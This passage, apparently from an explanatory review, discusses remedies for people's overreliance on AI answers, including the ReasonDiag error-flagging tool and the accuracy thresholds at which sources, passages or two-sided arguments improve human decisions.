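Suppose a model is asked how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. It uses 1992 as the launch year and calculates 2025 − 1992 = 33. The subtraction is correct, but the launch was in 1990, so the answer should be 35. ReasonDiag can flag the date as a factual error and show which later steps depend on it, so the reader can look up one date instead of reading the whole trace.

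The flags can be wrong too. The tool marks a factual claim as an error if it finds conflicting evidence or no evidence, because the researchers preferred false alarms to missed errors. A language model also has to translate ordinary sentences into formal logic before the solver can test them, so the solver may correctly test the wrong statement. Proof checkers have a similar problem, but a person can read the statement once, whereas this tool needs a separate translation for every step.

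Even an imperfect tool could save a lot of work. Suppose a trace has 100 steps, 2 of them wrong, and a tool flags 90% of wrong steps and 5% of sound ones. On average it would flag about 7 steps, roughly 5 of them sound, so a reader could check 7 steps instead of 100. But the tool would miss at least one of the two errors in about a fifth of such traces, and a reader who checks only the flagged steps would miss it too.

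The researchers evaluated ReasonDiag with a technical test of its error detection, two case studies and interviews with 16 people. They report that the tool helped people find faulty steps and their causes. They did not compare how many wrong answers people accept with and without it, so we can't say that it reduces overreliance.

### Every case, or only the doubtful ones?

Many of these experiments used an AI that was wrong much more often than people would tolerate at work. Theta and the fact-checking AI were both wrong half the time. A high error rate makes overreliance easier to measure, but it also makes remedies look better than they would with a more accurate AI, because there are more errors to catch and fewer correct answers that people might wrongly reject.

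For two-option tasks, the earlier formula implies that if a remedy lowers the share of wrong answers people accept by *w* points and raises the share of right answers they reject by *r* points, people become more accurate only if the AI's accuracy is below *w*/(*w* + *r*). The table applies this threshold to the results above.

| Change | Fall in mistakes when AI is wrong | Rise in mistakes when AI is right | Improves accuracy if the AI is right |
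|---|---|---|---|
| Add sources to a bare answer (Kim and colleagues) | 10.0 points | −6.2 points | At any rate |
| Remove the explanation but keep the sources (Kim and colleagues) | 8.7 points | 6.5 points | Less than 57% of the time |
| Replace one explanation with arguments on both sides (Si and colleagues) | 21 points | 14 points | Less than 60% of the time |
| Replace the explanation with passages (Si and colleagues) | 19 points | 8 points | Less than 70% of the time |

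These thresholds are rough, since they come from small differences and assume people would treat a more accurate AI the same way. They also count all mistakes as equally bad. If accepting a wrong answer does five times as much harm as rejecting a right one, replacing the explanation with passages is worthwhile until the AI is about 92% accurate. A hospital and a quiz website could therefore reasonably choose different remedies for the same AI.

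A forcing step that takes 20 seconds adds 100 minutes to the work of someone who handles 300 answers a day. If the AI is right 95% of the time, 95 of those minutes are spent on answers that were already right. People who also dislike the step have good reason to click through it without thinking, and managers who count completed cases have good reason to remove it. None of these experiments ran long enough to show whether either happens.

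Organisations could save time by using a remedy only when the AI is likely to be wrong. Si and colleagues suggest showing people the AI's explanation when it is probably right and passages when the explanation is probably wrong. Their published rates imply that if a system did this perfectly, people would be right about 80% of the time, compared with 76% for explanations alone, and would need only about 20 extra seconds per claim. But this would require a system that could already detect its own errors.

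A realistic system would have to predict which of its explanations are wrong. If it replaced half of the wrong explanations with passages and, by mistake, 10% of the right ones, people would be right about 77% of the time, roughly 1.5 points more than with explanations alone. The benefit depends mostly on how well the system can predict its own errors. When it assigns high confidence to a wrong explanation, it will still show that explanation, even though this is when people most need the passages.

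Using a remedy on only some cases may also change how people treat the others. Someone who gets a warning on one answer in ten may conclude that the other nine are safe. To test whether a selective remedy works, a company would therefore have to count both the wrong answers people catch with a warning and the wrong answers they accept without one.
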